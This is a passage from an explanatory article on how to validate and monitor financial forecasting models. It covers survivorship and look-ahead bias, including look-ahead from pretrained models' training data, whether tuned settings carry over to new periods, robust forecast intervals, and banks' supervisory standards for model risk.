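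The same article describes Fieberg, Poddig and Baitinger's study of 90 models that forecast market indices. Models that did well or badly over a 150-month sample tended to do the same in other periods, but the very best performers showed no significant persistence. Baitinger attributes this to investors adopting the most profitable models and competing away their advantage. Luck could produce the same result, since lucky models are overrepresented among the top performers. The study tested periods before and after the sample, which could help separate the two explanations, because competition that began after the sample cannot have lowered a model's returns before it.

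### Survivorship and look-ahead

Survivorship bias arises when a dataset leaves out companies that failed. It especially distorts estimates of the risk-return trade-off because risky companies fail more often. Suppose 5% of risky companies go bankrupt each year and the rest return 12%, while 0.5% of safe companies go bankrupt and the rest return 8%. Investors earn 6.4% on average in the risky group and 7.5% in the safe group. In a dataset of survivors, the average returns are 12% and 8%, so a model fitted to it would associate risk with higher returns, when risk actually cost investors about a point a year. Validation on the same dataset would seem to confirm the error. The remedy is to use the companies that existed at each date, as Li and colleagues did in their long test of language-model traders.

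Look-ahead means using information that investors did not yet have, and one small coding mistake can introduce it. In *SysTradeBench*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models write programs for 12 trading strategies. One failure was a command that shifted a data series in the wrong direction, so the program used a later value in an earlier decision. Their automated checks scan the code for such shifts and monitor the running program for use of future data.

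Pretrained models create a less visible form of look-ahead. A forecast for January 2010 may use only returns up to December 2009, but if the model's training data ran to 2015, its parameters reflect later events. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, measured this effect with five time series foundation models, each with versions trained on data up to successive year-ends. They gave every version the same past returns and compared the version whose training data ended the year before the forecast with the next three.

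The later versions of models trained on American shares forecast the American market less accurately in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. The median loss of accuracy was 5.9% of the squared error of a historical-average forecast. Investors using the later forecasts would also have been worse off, by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of guaranteed return a year in the United States and 2.1 points abroad, before trading costs. The 20 combinations are much weaker evidence than 20 independent tests because they involve closely related models and the same market.

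Let $u$ be the error of the original forecast and $d$ the change that a later version makes to it. The average squared error falls only if

$$2E[ud] > E[d^2]$$

To improve a forecast, a change has to move it in the direction that reduces the error, and by the right amount. The later versions often changed the forecasts a great deal. With one model, moving to the next year's version reversed the sign of the one-month American forecast in 27.9% of months. But the changes corrected too little of the original error to make up for their size. Chen and colleagues suggest that relations learned from later years may not suit earlier markets, which would be another case of distribution shift.

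Look-ahead is still a problem despite this result. When the training data included shares from around the world, the median effect on American forecasts became a gain of 1.4%. Evidence on language models is also mixed, and some studies have found that later training data improve their apparent performance. Whether look-ahead raises or lowers measured performance, the backtest no longer represents what an investor could have done. A forecaster should therefore record the last date in each forecast's inputs and the last date in the model's training data.

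### Whether chosen settings carry over

Forecasters use validation data to choose settings, but those settings may not suit the next period. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* with simulated market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and sell a share and earn the difference between the two prices. The robust market maker plans for market behaviour somewhat worse than in the training data. One setting controls how much worse, and another controls how the trader responds.

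The harder of two tests used 144 days of 2019 for training, the 48 trading days up to February 28, 2020 for choosing the settings, and the next 48, which included the COVID crash, for testing. The table gives Sharpe ratios for those last 48 days.

| Share | Ordinary version | Robust, chosen by profit | Robust, chosen by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 |
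| McCormick | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Twilio | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 |

The settings carried over well for Apple and Tesla, whose shares trade heavily. They did not help with McCormick, and for Twilio the result depended on the selection rule. Over both tests, the chosen settings beat the ordinary version in 12 of 16 comparisons (seven of eight in 2019 and five of eight in 2020). That is a good record, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that the robust settings did better for every share and period.

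Chen and colleagues argue that settings carry over best when market conditions in the validation and test periods are similar. Their results only partly support this. Trading in Apple changed a lot between the two periods, yet its settings carried over best. For Twilio, most conditions apart from the gap between buying and selling prices stayed similar, but the settings chosen by Sharpe ratio still failed. Each share had only one 48-day test per year, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Market makers hold shares only briefly, so the study has little bearing on whether a model's estimate of the risk premium will carry over.

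### Forecast intervals that allow for a shift

A forecaster can assume that the future will differ from the validation data by some limited amount, instead of testing whether the two will be alike. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to conformal prediction, which sets the width of a forecast interval from past errors. The method leaves the model unchanged and widens its intervals so that they still contain the outcome at the stated rate under any shift up to a chosen size $\rho$.

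This turns out to require only a more extreme percentile of the past errors. If $\rho$ is half the average squared proportional change in the probability of each outcome, the right percentile $b$ for 90% coverage solves

$$b - \sqrt{2\rho\,b(1-b)} = 0.90$$

The interval must cover 93.5% of past errors when $\rho$ = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical change of 14% in each probability, and 97.3% when $\rho$ = 0.1. If the actual shift is no larger than $\rho$, coverage falls below 90% only by an amount that shrinks as the validation sample grows. The proof assumes that the validation errors are independent, which is doubtful for daily returns because turbulent days cluster.

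Cauchois and colleagues choose $\rho$ by looking for the parts of the validation data where the intervals have the worst coverage. Each part must contain at least a set share of the observations, such as a third. They then widen the intervals until coverage is adequate there as well. In financial data, that part might be the most volatile third of months. This guards against a future made up of the worst conditions already in the sample, but not against conditions the sample doesn't contain.

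The tests used general regression data and photographs, not financial data. On new versions of two standard image collections, ordinary intervals (here, sets of possible labels) covered 88% of cases instead of 95%, and 80% instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more cases and were not much larger.

Financial markets can shift much further. If the volatility of forecast errors doubles, no finite $\rho$ in the formula above is large enough. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for this change is finite, about 0.81, but an interval that guards against every shift of that size must extend to an error that occurs on one day in about 80,000, and no share has a price history that long. An interval designed only for a doubling of volatility would need to extend only to the error that occurs on one day in 1,000.

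Wider intervals also don't change the forecast. In the three-asset example, a wide enough interval for C would include the −30% return, but the model would still rank C first.

### The small number of regimes

Smith and Timmermann found only five regimes in American share returns between 1950 and 2018. If a model passed a fair test in all five, and these were independent draws from the regimes that could occur, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The model would have to pass in 29 regimes without a failure to bring that limit below 10%. Validation therefore cannot certify that a model will work in the next regime, although a single clear failure is enough to reject a model that its designers meant to work in all markets.

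### Monitoring and supervision

No test before deployment can establish for certain that a model will work in the next market period, so the investor has to keep checking it while using it. Detecting a failure from returns alone can take years. If a strategy should earn the market's premium of 6% with a volatility of 16%, and its true premium has fallen to zero, the expected gap in returns takes about 19 years to become significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. For a strategy that should have a Sharpe ratio of 2, it takes about eight months.

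The model's exposure to the market is much easier to monitor. If a diversified portfolio has 5% volatility unrelated to the market, 60 days of returns are enough to estimate its beta with a standard error of about 0.04. An investor can therefore see within three months that a model's beta has risen from 1.0 to 1.5, possibly before the market falls. Investors can also quickly detect changes in volatility and in the distribution of the predictors.

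Frequent checks produce false alarms. An investor who runs an independent test at the 5% level every month has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. It helps to decide in advance which warnings will lead to a smaller position and which only to a closer look.

Bank supervisors have asked for similar checks. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked American banks to examine a model's reasoning, monitor it in use, compare its forecasts with outcomes, and have people independent of its developers challenge it. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority also included independent validation among the five principles in its statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. Supervisors revise such documents, so banks need to work from the current text.

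The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses numerical thresholds to check market-risk models. A bank compares each day's trading result with a loss that its model predicts will be exceeded on only 1% of days. If five or more losses exceed the predicted levels in a year, the bank's capital requirement rises. A correct model would reach five in 250 days about 11% of the time, and a model whose predicted levels were actually exceeded on 2% of days would stay below five about 44% of the time. The committee also requires banks to base their estimates of possible losses on the most severe year in a history that goes back at least to 2007, so a long calm period cannot by itself make a risky portfolio look safe.
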